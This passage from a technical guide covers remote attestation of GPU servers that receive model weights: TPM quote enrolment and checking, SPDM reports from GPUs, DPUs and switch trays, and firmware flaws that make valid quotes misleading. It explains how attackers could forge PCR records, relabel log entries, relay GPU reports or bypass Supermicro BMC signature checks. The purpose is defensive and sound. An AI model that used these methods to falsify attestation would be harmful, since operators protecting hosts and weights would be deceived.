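- Do the measurements cover firmware that the driver loads, as well as firmware in flash memory?
- Does the maker publish signed reference values for every firmware release, including urgent fixes?
- Does the report work in the mode that the operator will use, and can the operator collect it without going through the host's driver?

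If the manufacturer publishes no reference values, the operator has to rely on trust on first use, which means recording a new device's measurements and comparing later reports with them.

Caliptra may make these comparisons easier. It is an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022. A Caliptra block starts from its own read-only code, measures the first firmware, and derives keys with DICE. It can also store and sign measurements of other firmware on the chip.

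Anyone can read Caliptra's hardware description and firmware, whereas Gu and colleagues had to work out NVIDIA's design from the outside. This openness does not guarantee that a particular chip contains an unmodified copy, and most of the chip's other firmware may remain closed. The chip's maker also decides which parts Caliptra measures. A buyer who sees "Contains Caliptra" on a data sheet should therefore ask which version it is and which firmware the signed measurements cover.

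### External root-of-trust chips and switch trays

An external root of trust is a separate security chip that protects another component's flash memory. On an NVIDIA GPU board, it controls updates to the flash, checks the flash contents at power-on, and can report on both itself and the flash without using the host's driver. The operator can therefore use it as a second check on the stored GPU firmware, but not on the files that the driver sends later.

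NVIDIA's documentation for the GB200 switch tray, updated in March 2026, gives a full example of how these chips work together. A switch tray is a separate unit in the rack whose NVSwitch chips carry traffic between GPUs in different servers. It has its own CPU, BMC and operating system, so it needs its own checks.

| Component that signs | What it reports on | How the verifier gets the report |
|---|---|---|
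| BMC's external root of trust | BMC firmware | SPDM, through the BMC or the switch's operating system |
| FPGA's external root of trust | Configuration of the programmable logic chip (FPGA) | The same |
| CPU's external root of trust | UEFI firmware | The same |
| External roots of trust for the two NVSwitches | Switch firmware | The same |
| TPM | Bootloaders and UEFI settings | TPM quote, through the switch's operating system only |

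Each protected component has two flash chips, and its root of trust reports on both. Otherwise, a bad image in the spare chip could go unnoticed until the component switched to it. The root of trust also measures the two internal regions that hold its own firmware.

The operator uses Redfish, a standard server management interface, to collect the SPDM reports through the BMC. After logging in, the operator follows these steps.

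1. List the entries under `ComponentIntegrity`, which names each component that can report.
2. Download the component's certificate chain. NVIDIA keeps its own chain in slot 0.
3. Call the action `SPDMGetSignedMeasurements` with a new nonce, slot 0 and the value `0xFF`, which requests all measurements.
4. Wait for the BMC to finish the task, then download the signed result.

As in Google's design, the BMC only carries a signed result. A compromised BMC can withhold a report but should not be able to forge one, because it cannot read the root of trust's key. The switch's command-line tool lets the operator omit the nonce, and the BMC then generates one. The operator should always supply the nonce, because a compromised BMC could otherwise replay an old report with its matching nonce.

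NVIDIA publishes the expected values in a standard format called CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest). According to NVIDIA, the two NVSwitches share one set of values because they should run the same firmware, except briefly during an update. A mismatch of a few minutes during a maintenance window is probably harmless, but one that lasts until the next day needs an explanation.

The published values for the switch's TPM are much less complete. NVIDIA (2025) lists reference values for PCR 0, which covers the firmware, and PCR 7, which covers the Secure Boot policy. It lists none for PCR 4, which records shim, GRUB and the kernel. An operator who checks only NVIDIA's values would therefore accept any bootloader that Secure Boot allows, including an old vulnerable one. To detect such a bootloader, the operator can record PCR 4 on a tray with a known software release and approve that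 value for other trays of the same type.

### DPUs and network cards

The DPUs that NVIDIA's Infra Controller manages have no TPM, but a verifier can check a DPU's firmware through SPDM. NVIDIA introduced SPDM support in the BlueField-3 DPU and the ConnectX-7 network card. These devices use a root of trust inside the chip. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also lists ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and the switch chip for sixth-generation NVLink, which connects NVIDIA's GPUs.

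The BlueField's BMC offers the same Redfish action as the switch tray. An example in the NVIDIA manual requests only measurements 2 and 5 from a network device. This is convenient for quickly checking one firmware component, but an admission check should request every measurement, since an intruder may have changed something that the shorter list leaves out.

The operating system on a BlueField DPU's Arm cores can see or redirect the host's network traffic. Before relying on an SPDM report, the operator should check whether the report's measurements include that operating system. If they cover only the firmware, the operator could enforce signatures on the DPU's operating system and reinstall it between tenants. This reduces the risk but doesn't prove to a remote verifier what is running.

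### The BMC, and what Broken Trust found

The TPM's record is weak evidence about the BMC. The Trusted Computing Group's profile classes a BMC as a "non-host platform" and requires the UEFI firmware to try to detect it and record details such as its type and version. If something other than the UEFI firmware can update the BMC, the BMC's code belongs in PCR 2. The profile lists this measurement as mandatory but also gives a rule for what to do "if measured", so a verifier should not assume the entry exists. NVIDIA's summary of the Dell log mentions no BMC entry.

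Most servers rely on the BMC to check the signature on its own updates. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) shows how this check repeatedly failed on Supermicro server boards.

One Supermicro design stores a table inside the firmware image that lists each region's position and size, and whether the signature covers it. The BMC used this table to decide which parts of the image to hash. An attacker could replace the table with one that pointed the check at a copy of the original signed data, and put their own code in the locations from which the BMC started. The signature check would then pass even though it didn't cover the code that ran.

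| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Supermicro fixed the first flaw by limiting where regions could be and which ones could count as signed |
| May 2025 | Binarly bypassed the fix by moving all the signed regions to one of the permitted positions and adding a false "bootloader" entry |
| September 2025 | Supermicro released a second fix, which checked the position of one important region but removed the earlier limits |
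| October 2025 | Binarly bypassed this fix by again adding regions at positions of its own choice |
| January 2026 | Supermicro released a third fix, which restricts the positions of all regions and also checks the size and attributes of some |

Binarly also found flaws in a similar design used on newer boards. Matrosov and Pagani say that the January 2026 firmware mitigates the problems, but Supermicro did not replace the signing keys on the two boards they examined, the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F, so signatures on the vulnerable releases remain valid. Other changes currently prevent an attacker from going back to those releases, though the researchers warn that this may not last. On the X13SEM-F, the older checks ran in an isolated part of the BMC's processor, but Supermicro put the new ones in an ordinary software library, where an attacker with root access to the BMC could bypass them.

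The research covers one manufacturer, and neither board is representative of all Supermicro GPU servers. Operators would need to check Supermicro's security notices for their own model. The attacks depended on how Supermicro chose the data to check and did not break the signature algorithm, so they do not show that firmware signature checks are useless.

An external root of trust could catch this kind of attack if it hashed the BMC's whole flash chip and the verifier compared the result with the maker's published value, since moving the regions would change the hash. If the external chip instead read the same table from the image to decide what to hash, the attacker might fool it the same way. Before relying on a BMC measurement, the operator should therefore check which addresses it covers and where the measuring chip gets that list.

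## Requesting and checking a quote

A verifier enrols each host's TPM once, then repeats a short exchange whenever it needs to check what the host booted. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes the exchange for routers, switches and firewalls, and most of it applies unchanged to an accelerator host.

### The steps

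Steps 1 and 2 are the enrolment. The verifier repeats steps 3 to 8 at every check.

1. The verifier checks that the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key leads to the chip maker's root key. It stores the certificate with the server's serial number.
2. The host's TPM creates an attestation key. The verifier then sends a challenge, called credential activation, that the host can answer only if both keys are in the same TPM.
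3. The verifier sends a new random nonce, a list of the PCRs it wants, and the hash bank to read them from.
4. The host returns the quote, its signature, the PCR values and the event logs.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the enrolled attestation key and confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent. It also compares the reset counter and clock with those in the last quote it accepted.
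6. Starting from each PCR's initial value, the verifier repeats every extend operation in the logs.
7. The verifier joins the resulting PCR values, hashes them and compares the result with the PCR digest in the quote.
8. The verifier compares the logged measurements with its policy.

The TPM signs only the digest in step 7, so the verifier cannot trust the PCR values from step 4 until it has hashed them and the result matches that digest. Fedorkow and colleagues let the verifier skip the log for a PCR that already has an approved value. This works for PCR 3 on most hosts, but not for PCR 10.

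They also recommend a limit on the time between sending the nonce and checking the answer. A minute is probably enough for the host's quote, but GPU reports can take longer. Intel warns that a nonce may expire while its service waits for NVIDIA's, in which case the verifier should start again with a new one.

### Tying the attestation key to the TPM

The endorsement key's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. According to broken-by-design.fr, endorsement keys can generally only decrypt, so the TPM needs an attestation key to sign quotes. The verifier must then check that the attestation key is in that TPM and not in a file on an attacker's computer.

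In *Peacock*, Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues (2026) describe a basic protocol in which the verifier encrypts a secret with the TPM's endorsement key, then requests a quote that includes the decrypted secret. They point out that the verifier must also confirm that the attestation key belongs to the TPM. Otherwise an intruder could have the real TPM decrypt the secret, then put it in a false quote signed by a key held in ordinary software.

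Credential activation closes this gap by making the secret depend on both keys.

1. The host sends the endorsement certificate and the public part of the attestation key, which includes a list of the key's attributes.
2. The verifier hashes that public part. The result is the attestation key's name.
3. The verifier chooses a random seed and a random secret. It encrypts the seed with the endorsement key, and encrypts the secret with `KDF(seed, attestation key name)`.
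4. The TPM decrypts the seed, calculates the same key from the name of the attestation key loaded in it, and recovers the secret.
5. The host returns the secret. If it is correct, the verifier stores the attestation key as belonging to that TPM.

If the named key is not loaded in the TPM, the calculation in step 4 gives the wrong result and the TPM releases nothing.

The verifier must also check the attestation key's attributes. `fixedTPM` means the key cannot leave the chip. `restricted` means the TPM will not use the key to sign outside data that looks like one of the TPM's own attestations. If the verifier accepted an unrestricted key, an intruder with root access could write a false quote and have the real TPM sign it. The intruder cannot misreport the attributes, because the key's name is computed from data that includes them.

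Some manufacturers install an attestation key and its certificate in the factory, so the operator can skip the challenge. Fedorkow and colleagues require this for network equipment. The attestation certificate and the device's identity certificate must name the same device and carry the same manufacturer's signature. A mismatch may mean the quote comes from a different machine.

Neither method shows which server the TPM is in, which matters if an intruder can relay quotes from another machine. The operator's record of which server holds the TPM is the serial number from step 1 of the enrolment, so somebody who has checked the server should supply that number, not the host's software.

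### What the quote contains

docs.rs' *TPMS_ATTEST*, a page of documentation for programmers, lists the seven fields of the structure that the TPM signs. In a quote the last field has two parts, which wolfSSL's *TPMS_QUOTE_INFO* gives as the PCR selection and the PCR digest.

| Field | Contents | What checking it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `magic` | A fixed value that begins every statement the TPM generates | Accepting data that other software composed |
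| `type` | The kind of statement, here a quote | Passing off another kind of TPM statement as a quote |
| `qualifiedSigner` | A name for the signing key and its place in the TPM's key hierarchy | Confusing the enrolled key with another |
| `extraData` | The verifier's nonce | Replaying an old quote |
| `clockInfo` | Clock, reset count, restart count and a "safe" flag | Missing a restart since the last check |
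| `firmwareVersion` | The version of the TPM's own firmware | Overlooking a TPM with a known flaw |
| `pcrSelect` | The PCRs and hash banks that the quote covers | Leaving out a register or quoting an empty bank |
| `pcrDigest` | One hash of all the selected PCR values | Changing a PCR value on the way to the verifier |

If the signing key has the `restricted` attribute, checking `magic` confirms that the signed structure came from the TPM, because such a key cannot sign outside data that begins with this value. Yubico's *Source code for fido2.attestation.tpm*, which checks TPM statements for user logins, rejects any that begin with a different value.

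tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the manual page for a command that reads the TPM's clock, defines the counters. The clock gives the number of milliseconds for which the TPM has had power since somebody last cleared it, and the reset count gives the number of TPM resets since then. If the reset count has gone up by one, the host has probably restarted and the PCRs hold a new record. An increase that nobody can match to a planned restart needs an explanation. If the count has gone down, somebody has cleared the TPM.

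The TPM adds a secret offset to the firmware version, reset count and restart count in a quote if the key is outside its endorsement and platform hierarchies. This step, which appears in Android's *Attest spt*, a copy of the TPM reference code, stops different verifiers from using the numbers to recognise the same machine. Because the offset is always the same for a given key, the verifier can still see that the reset count has risen by one, but it can't compare the firmware version with a published list. An operator who wants to do that should create the attestation key in the endorsement hierarchy.

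### Replaying the log

The earlier toy function, h(x, y) = (7x + y) mod 101, shows how a replay exposes an edited log. Suppose PCR 4 starts at 0 and the host extends the measurements 5, 9 and 20 into it.

- Extending 5 gives 5, extending 9 gives 7 × 5 + 9 = 44, and extending 20 gives 7 × 44 + 20 = 328, which leaves 25. The TPM signs a digest that includes 25.
- An intruder changes the 9 in the log to 12, the hash of an approved bootloader. The replay now gives 5, then 47, then 7 × 47 + 20 = 349, which leaves 46.

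The verifier gets 46 where the TPM had 25, and rejects the log. The mismatch shows that there is an error in PCR 4's entries, but not where it is. For the same reason, the verifier needs every entry for a PCR before it can trust any of them.

If the host uses IMA, PCR 10 can change between signing the quote and copying the log. The host should therefore request the quote first. The verifier will then find that the replayed log matches the quote partway through, and can leave the later entries until the next check.

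Lacko and Švenda distinguish between a correct log and a complete one. A successful replay shows that the log is correct, meaning that its entries account for the PCR values, but not that the host measured every component it ran.

### Labels that the signature does not protect

An intruder can edit a boot program's event data without causing a mismatch with the PCR. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* warns that the same is true of an entry's type.

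Suppose the verifier requires every entry of type `EV_EFI_BOOT_SERVICES_APPLICATION` to have an approved hash. An intruder boots a malicious loader and then changes its entry's type to `EV_EFI_ACTION`, which firmware uses for short notes about the boot. The hash is still in the log, so the replay succeeds, but the rule no longer applies to the entry.

To prevent this, the verifier should work from the hashes and treat the labels as hints:

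- Every hash in a PCR that matters must match something the policy allows, whatever its label. An entry that matches no rule should cause a rejection.
- Where the hash does cover the event data, as with separators, short notes and Secure Boot variables, the verifier should hash the data itself before relying on it. In the example, the hash of the supposed note would not match its text, which would expose the loader.
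- The verifier can show the logged path or address of a boot program or firmware volume to an administrator but should not base a decision on it.

Relabelling the loader's entry as `EV_NO_ACTION` would not work, because the verifier leaves such entries out of the replay and would get the wrong PCR value.

Some entries are hard to evaluate even when their labels are accurate. Unmitigated Risk reports that the description of a firmware block is often just a memory address and a size, and that Dell records configuration data in PCR 6 in a format it has not documented. The verifier can only compare the hashes of these entries with those from an approved boot.

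### A worked example with eight GPUs

Suppose the operator in the rented data centre is ready to send the model's weights to its eight-GPU server. The host boots a unified kernel image (UKI) with a sealed root filesystem. At installation, the operator enrolled the TPM and recorded the identifiers of all eight GPUs.

The verifier generates a 32-byte nonce and sends it to the host with a request for PCRs 0 to 7, 11 and 12 from the SHA-256 bank. It also requests a report from each GPU with the same nonce. The host returns one signed quote and eight signed GPU reports, along with the firmware log, systemd's log and the GPUs' certificate chains.

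The quote's signature and nonce are correct. The reset count is the same as in yesterday's quote and the clock has advanced by about 86.4 million milliseconds, or one day, so the host has not restarted. The verifier replays both logs and gets ten PCR values of 32 bytes each. It hashes these 320 bytes, finds that the hash equals the signed PCR digest, and then confirms that the policy allows every event.

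For each GPU report, the verifier confirms the nonce and runs the signature, manifest and version checks described earlier. It then confirms that the eight identifiers are all different and match the eight on record, and the host passes.

The next table shows what would happen after four changes.

| Change | What fails | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel update that the policy does not yet allow | Evaluation of the events in PCRs 4 and 11 | Signature, nonce, replay and all GPU checks |
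| Old quote, replayed with its old log | Nonce | Signature, replay and evaluation of the events |
| Current log with one hash changed | Comparison with the PCR digest | Signature, nonce and all GPU checks |
| One GPU swapped for another of the same model and firmware | Comparison of GPU identifiers | Every other check |

The kernel update is the only harmless change here, and probably the most common. The failure correctly shows that the host started a kernel nobody has approved. The reset count will also have gone up, because the host restarted to load the new kernel.

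In the replay, the old log matches the old PCR values, so the verifier relies mainly on the nonce to detect the attack. If it has already accepted a later quote from the same TPM, it can also detect the replay from the earlier clock value.

A verifier could easily miss the swapped GPU. Intel publishes sample policies for its attestation service that check signatures, measurements, the GPU model, and the driver and VBIOS versions. A genuine replacement with approved firmware would pass all these checks. Each GPU's results also include an identifier called `ueid`, but the sample policies don't check it. The operator has to add a rule that compares each `ueid` with a recorded value, and update the record whenever a technician replaces a GPU.

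If the replacement has the wrong firmware, the failure is more obvious. In one of Intel's examples, GPU-0 passes while GPU-1 has the measurement result `comparison-fail`, and the overall result is `false`. The operator can tell from the individual results which GPU to investigate.

### Showing that the host and the GPUs are one machine

The nine signatures in the example come from nine devices, and each covers only its own device's evidence. A nonce shows only that each device answered recently. An intruder who controls a proxy in front of the host could send the same nonce to eight good GPUs in another server and return their reports with this host's quote. All the signatures would be valid, but the weights would go to this host's GPUs, which nobody had checked.

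The standards offer little help with determining which component each TPM in a machine has measured. IETF's *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022), a draft data format for requesting quotes, leaves out of scope how a verifier gets this information. Operators can choose from three methods.

| Method | What it adds | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a record of each server's TPM and GPUs | The GPUs are the ones installed in this server | Somebody moves the GPUs and relays their reports |
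| Include a hash of the GPU reports in the host's quote | The host's TPM has signed for this exact set of reports | Altered host software submits another server's reports |
| Send data through an encrypted session with each GPU | Only a GPU that holds the session key can read the data | Altered host software leaks the data or session key |

A platform certificate contains the manufacturer's list of a server's components. If the server comes with one that includes the GPUs, the operator can use it as the record of identifiers instead of collecting them by hand, but it becomes out of date the first time a component is replaced.

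To put the GPU reports into the quote, the host collects them first, using the verifier's nonce. It then requests a quote with this value in the nonce field:

`SHA-256(nonce || report 1 || … || report 8)`

The 32-byte result fits because the TPM accepts a nonce up to the length of the hash in use. The verifier calculates the same value from the reports it received, so a proxy cannot replace a report without invalidating the quote. But the TPM signs whatever value the host's software gives it, so this works only if that software is trustworthy. The verifier should trust the link between the reports and the quote only if the same quote shows an approved boot. Even then, an intruder who took over the host after startup could defeat it.

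The encrypted session is the strongest of the three because it protects the data as well as the evidence. Intel describes how a confidential virtual machine and a GPU exchange keys to create an encrypted channel. The weights can reach only a GPU that has passed the check if the software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's report before using the channel and the report belongs to the GPU at the other end.

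Intel's service can return the CPU's and GPUs' results in one signed token, which Intel calls composite attestation. The service collects the two kinds of evidence independently, and in its sample token they have different nonces. The token therefore shows that both passed, but does not by itself show that the GPUs are attached to the virtual machine.

On a server in ordinary mode, it makes sense to combine the record with the hash in the quote. Both require few resources, and an intruder would have to defeat both to substitute a GPU.

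A valid quote does not show which machine is at the other end of the network connection that carried it, so the connection needs checking too. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) describes a third TPM key that identifies the host on the network. Unlike the attestation key, this key can sign anything, so the operator seals it to approved PCR values. A host that starts with altered software then can't use the key to authenticate.

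### Signature algorithms and post-quantum support

Today's TPMs sign quotes with RSA or with elliptic-curve algorithms such as ECDSA. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate either kind of private key from its public key. An attacker with the private attestation key could sign quotes containing any PCR values and any nonce, without the TPM. With the private endorsement key, the attacker could answer the credential activation challenge and enrol an attestation key kept in software.

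The Trusted Computing Group added the two replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 specification. ML-KEM, an algorithm for agreeing on a shared secret, can take over the endorsement key's role in credential activation, and ML-DSA can sign quotes. A medium-strength ML-DSA signature is 3,309 bytes, about 13 times the size of a signature from a 2,048-bit RSA key, so version 1.07 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* adds support for larger data transfers.

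Few chips can use the new algorithms yet. The Infineon SLB 9672 has had post-quantum protection since 2022, but Infineon's *Future-proof security solution* describes it as covering firmware updates, not quotes. Infineon is adding ML-KEM and ML-DSA to its next generation of TPMs, according to AAP's *Infineon advances Physical AI security against quantum-era threats with certified TPM solution*.

One Infineon chip with the new signatures, the SLB9678, has already run in a public demonstration. In *wolfTPM Now Supports the Infineon SLB9678 with Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Ishikiriyama (2026) reports that the chip created ML-DSA signatures and read all 24 PCRs. The demonstration used a small microcontroller board, and Ishikiriyama does not list a quote signed with ML-DSA among the results. The report comes from wolfSSL, which develops the software used in the demonstration.

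SEALSQ (2026) said in September that its QVault TPM was on track to be the first on the market with the version 1.85 algorithms in silicon. According to Quantum Computing Report, however, QVault's factory-installed endorsement certificates use RSA and elliptic curves. The operator could then receive quotes signed with ML-DSA but would still rely on the older algorithms when enrolling the chip.

Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) gives buyers two terms to look for. A "PQC-ready" TPM meets version 1.07 of the profile, while a "PQC-upgradable" one can meet it after a secure update. As of August 2026, the group had not opened certification, so buyers had to rely on vendors' claims. The group also cautions that a PQC-ready TPM does not make the platform ready. On a GPU server, the GPUs, network cards and external root-of-trust chips all sign with their own keys.

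The question became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and are not an immediate threat to the public.

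The statement does not show that anyone can forge a TPM quote today, so it is no reason to stop using attestation. Operators also can't tell from it which algorithms are weak, so it does not assure them that RSA or ECDSA is safe. SHA-256, which the PCRs depend on, is probably unaffected, because one of the NIST post-quantum standards can use it as a building block, but the companies did not address SHA-256 directly.

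The statement does strengthen the case for moving sooner. Both companies now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they had joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in supporting US government guidance to speed up the migration.

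Operators cannot make this change through a setting on most existing servers, because the TPMs lack the new algorithms. An operator can list the algorithms that each host's TPM and GPUs use, make sure its verifier can accept ML-DSA, and ask for a PQC-ready TPM with an ML-KEM endorsement certificate in its next purchase. Secrets sent to the host are the more urgent problem. If RSA were broken in 2030, an eavesdropper who had recorded a model's decryption key sent under RSA encryption in 2026 could decrypt it. The eavesdropper could not reuse a quote from 2026, because its nonce would be out of date.

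## How firmware flaws make a valid quote misleading

Checking the signature, the nonce and the log shows that the TPM received exactly the logged measurements in that order, but not that they describe the software now running. Wisehart's claim that "we know the exact state a host is in" after a reboot, barring extensive physical tampering, is true only if the firmware has no exploitable flaw. In 2026, Google and Anthropic each found such a flaw that an attacker can reach over the network.

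### Why an altered program normally appears in the record

The argument for trusting a measured boot is inductive. It establishes a claim for the first stage, S0, which is the root of trust for measurement, then shows that if the claim holds for one stage, it also holds for the next (S1, S2 and so on). The argument depends on three assumptions.

- S0 sends the TPM the true hash of S1 before running it.
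- Every stage with an approved hash does the same for the stage after it.
- Nobody can remove a measurement from a PCR.

Suppose an intruder has altered some of the stages, the first of which in boot order is S4. S0 to S3 are unaltered, so each sent the TPM the true hash of the next stage before starting it. S4 can then add false entries, but its own hash is already in the register. The verifier finds that this hash is not on its list and rejects the host. The same reasoning applies wherever the first altered stage comes in the sequence.

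The second assumption is the weak point. An approved hash is good evidence that a boot stage's code was written to measure the next stage. But an attacker who exploits a memory error can take over the boot stage while it runs, as with the inference server, and the stage's recorded hash will still be the approved one. After that, the argument gives no assurance about any later stage.

The TPM cannot detect a mismatch between a measurement and the boot program, because it never receives the program. For example, in the copy of EDK II that QEMU distributes, the code for older TPM 1.2 chips hashes the boot program and sends the chip only the result.

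The forgery takes little work, as the toy function h(x, y) = (7x + y) mod 101 shows. In the earlier example, an honest boot extended 5, 9 and 20 into PCR 4 and ended at 25. Suppose 20 is the hash of the approved bootloader, and an attacker takes over the firmware when the register holds 44. The attacker's bootloader has the hash 31. Honest firmware would extend 31, leaving PCR 4 at (7 × 44 + 31) mod 101 = 36. The attacker extends 20 instead and then starts their own bootloader, so PCR 4 ends at 25, as it does on a healthy host.

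Replacing the toy function with SHA-256 would not help, because the attacker only has to repeat the calls that honest firmware would have made, without reversing the hash function.

### A network-boot flaw from 2008

CVE-2026-97631 is a flaw in EDK II's driver for PXE (Preboot Execution Environment), which lets a server load its operating system over the network. Data centres use PXE to install and rebuild servers in bulk.

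While a host boots this way, the driver accepts ICMP error messages, which network equipment sends to report delivery problems, and copies each one into a 504-byte field. *Critical UEFI Firmware Flaw Could Expose Millions of Servers* (Baran, 2026) reports that the copying code does not stop at the end of the field and miscalculates where to put the later pieces of a message. A long message therefore overwrites memory beyond the field. Without a password, an attacker can make the boot hang or, if they know the exact firmware build, run code with the firmware's full privileges. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

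The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's account that maintainers had since revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects, which feed programs large numbers of unusual inputs, had tested it. Quarkslab's *PixieFail* describes nine earlier vulnerabilities, disclosed in January 2024, in the IPv6 code of the surrounding network package.

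The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026, and that an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September from the source code alone. Google's team used a review system built on the company's Gemini models. Before an engineer sees a possible bug, the system cross-checks it and tests whether an attacker could reach it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how Anthropic then helped patch the flaw. By then the network package had been without a designated maintainer for about three years.

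Google's engineers also built a working attack in their lab. Their code repaired the damaged memory so the machine would not crash, then changed the firmware's signature checks in memory. Google's Dan Holmes-Mitra wrote that, with Secure Boot still enabled, "the firmware booted an unsigned OS image without complaint."

As The Hacker News describes it, this demonstration defeated Secure Boot and did not involve a forged TPM record. If Google's code changed only the signature checks, the firmware would still have measured the unsigned system, and a verifier would have found that system's hash in PCR 4. However, the measuring code runs in the same memory and with the same privileges as the signature checks, which suggests that an attacker who can change the checks should also be able to change the measuring code and forge the record.

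Baran says the attack message can come from any distance, while Faisal limits the danger to attackers on the local network. Both can be right, because ICMP messages can cross the internet but a well-run provisioning network does not accept them from outside. In a data centre, the attacker is more likely to be someone who already controls another machine on that network, such as a neighbouring server or a DPU.

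Faisal estimates the exposed period at a few seconds to a few minutes per boot. That is short, but it recurs every time a provider rebuilds a server after a tenant leaves. An attacker must know the exact firmware build, but this gives a GPU fleet little protection because the hosts are usually identical, and an attacker can study one rented server to prepare for the rest.

### Which registers would stay truthful

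How a firmware flaw affects a quote depends on when the attacker takes over. The PXE driver starts listening only when the firmware tries a boot option, so the attacker's code should run after the firmware has extended the separators into PCRs 0 to 6. This is inferred from the normal order of a UEFI boot, not from a test.

| PCR | Still truthful | Open to forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Root of trust and firmware version | Nothing that the firmware should already have recorded |
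| 1, 2, 3 and 6 | Settings, boot entries, card drivers and the maker's own data | The same |
| 4 | The note that the firmware called a boot option, and the separator | The hash of the boot program |
| 5 | The separator | The entries for the handover to the operating system |
| 7 | Secure Boot settings, keys and lists | The certificate that approved the boot program |
| 8 to 15 | Nothing, because they are still at zero | Everything about GRUB, the kernel, the UKI and IMA |
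| 17 to 22 | Whether a dynamic launch took place | Nothing, as long as the CPU enforces the localities |

An attacker can still extend PCR 0, but cannot disguise one firmware version as another by doing so. On hosts where systemd adds `os-separator` to PCR 0, the attacker can add it too, but the firmware's entries still come before it.

The Secure Boot entry in PCR 7 would be true, because Secure Boot was on when the firmware recorded the setting. But the verifier would wrongly conclude from the later certificate entry that the firmware had checked the boot program against db, when the attacker's code had switched that check off.

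An attacker can easily obtain the values to forge. Anyone with a copy of the host's UKI can calculate PCR 11 in advance. For PCR 10, the attacker can write an IMA log that lists only approved files. PCR 15 can contain a value derived from the disk key. That value is harder to guess, but an attacker who has seen the host's log from an earlier boot can reuse the logged hash.

Everything else about the quote would be correct. The TPM would sign it with the enrolled key, include the right nonce and give the correct reset count. The reports from the eight GPUs would also pass verification, because the attacker has not changed the GPUs' firmware.

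The TPM would also give the attacker's operating system any keys that the operator had sealed to approved PCR values, because it can check the boot only through those values.

A flaw that an attacker can reach earlier in startup would leave fewer reliable entries. Baran gives the example of LogoFAIL, a set of flaws in the code that reads the maker's logo image. An attacker who took over at that point could also falsify any later entries for card drivers and boot settings. PCR 0 should still identify the firmware if the firmware measured the volume containing the faulty code before running it.

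### Measuring one partition table and using another

The induction argument also assumes that each stage uses the same bytes it measures. CVE-2024-13745 breaks this assumption without any memory error, because two parts of EDK II read the same disk's partition table differently (Suhanov, 2026, *CVE-2024-13745, EDK II*).

The driver that finds the partitions verifies the partition table's checksums and, if the main copy fails, uses the backup copy at the end of the disk. The code that measures the table into PCR 5 reads the main copy without verifying the checksums, and it skips unused entries. Damage to an unused entry therefore makes the driver reject the main copy without changing the measurement. The firmware can then record the expected partition layout while using a different one that the attacker has prepared. The operating system may read the disk in yet another way.

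Suhanov calls this a data-only attack because no unexpected program runs. The hashes in PCR 4 and the quote are all correct. The harm depends on what the operating system does with the table. One earlier vulnerability, CVE-2024-43513, relied on the attacker setting a no-automount flag in a partition's metadata.

AWS's *CVE-2024-13745* (2026) warns that a system may appear trusted while using a malicious partition layout. Debian's *CVE-2024-13745* calls the flaw a minor issue, though it shows every listed version of the distribution's EDK II package as vulnerable. Debian's view seems more accurate for a GPU host with a sealed root filesystem, because the root hash still covers the image's contents wherever the partition is on the disk, and many verifiers ignore PCR 5 because it varies between hosts. A host that chooses a partition by its label or type, without checking its contents, is at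 greater risk.

Suhanov reported the flaw privately in December 2024 and published it on 29 May 2026, when he knew of no fix. The copy of EDK II that QEMU distributes now contains a fix for TPM 1.2. With this fix, the measuring code uses the same strict routine as the driver and the same rules for choosing the backup. If neither the primary nor the backup is valid, the code measures nothing, so a verifier that expects a partition entry should treat a missing one as a fault.

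The hardware check at the start of the boot had a similar weakness. TianoCore's *BootGuard TOCTOU* describes CVE-2019-11098, a "time of check to time of use" flaw. Boot Guard checked the first block of firmware, but the firmware could later read some of its code from the flash chip again. Someone with equipment attached to the chip could change the code between the two reads. TianoCore rated the flaw 7.1 because it requires physical access.

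### Memory errors in the measuring code

Measured boot adds code to the firmware, and some of that code must read files from an untrusted disk or network before anyone has approved them. Two older EDK II flaws were in this code. Rathi (2024), in *Bug 2257582 (CVE-2022-36763)*, records that the function measuring the partition table could write beyond the memory set aside for it. Tenable's *CVE-2022-36764* describes the same kind of error in the function that measures boot programs.

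Firmware normally records a program's hash in the TPM before running it, even if the program is malicious. If the measuring code has a flaw, however, an attacker's file might take control while the firmware is still preparing to measure it. In the version of the program-measuring function that QEMU distributes for TPM 1.2, the firmware fills in the log entry first, then hashes the program and extends the PCR. An attacker who exploited an error in filling in the log entry could take control before the program's hash reached the TPM, then send an approved hash instead.

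The vulnerability database GCVE lists EDK II releases up to 202311 as affected by both flaws. It includes assessments by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which found no exploitation of either. CISA rated the possible technical impact as total for the flaw in the function that measures programs and partial for the flaw in the one that measures partition tables.

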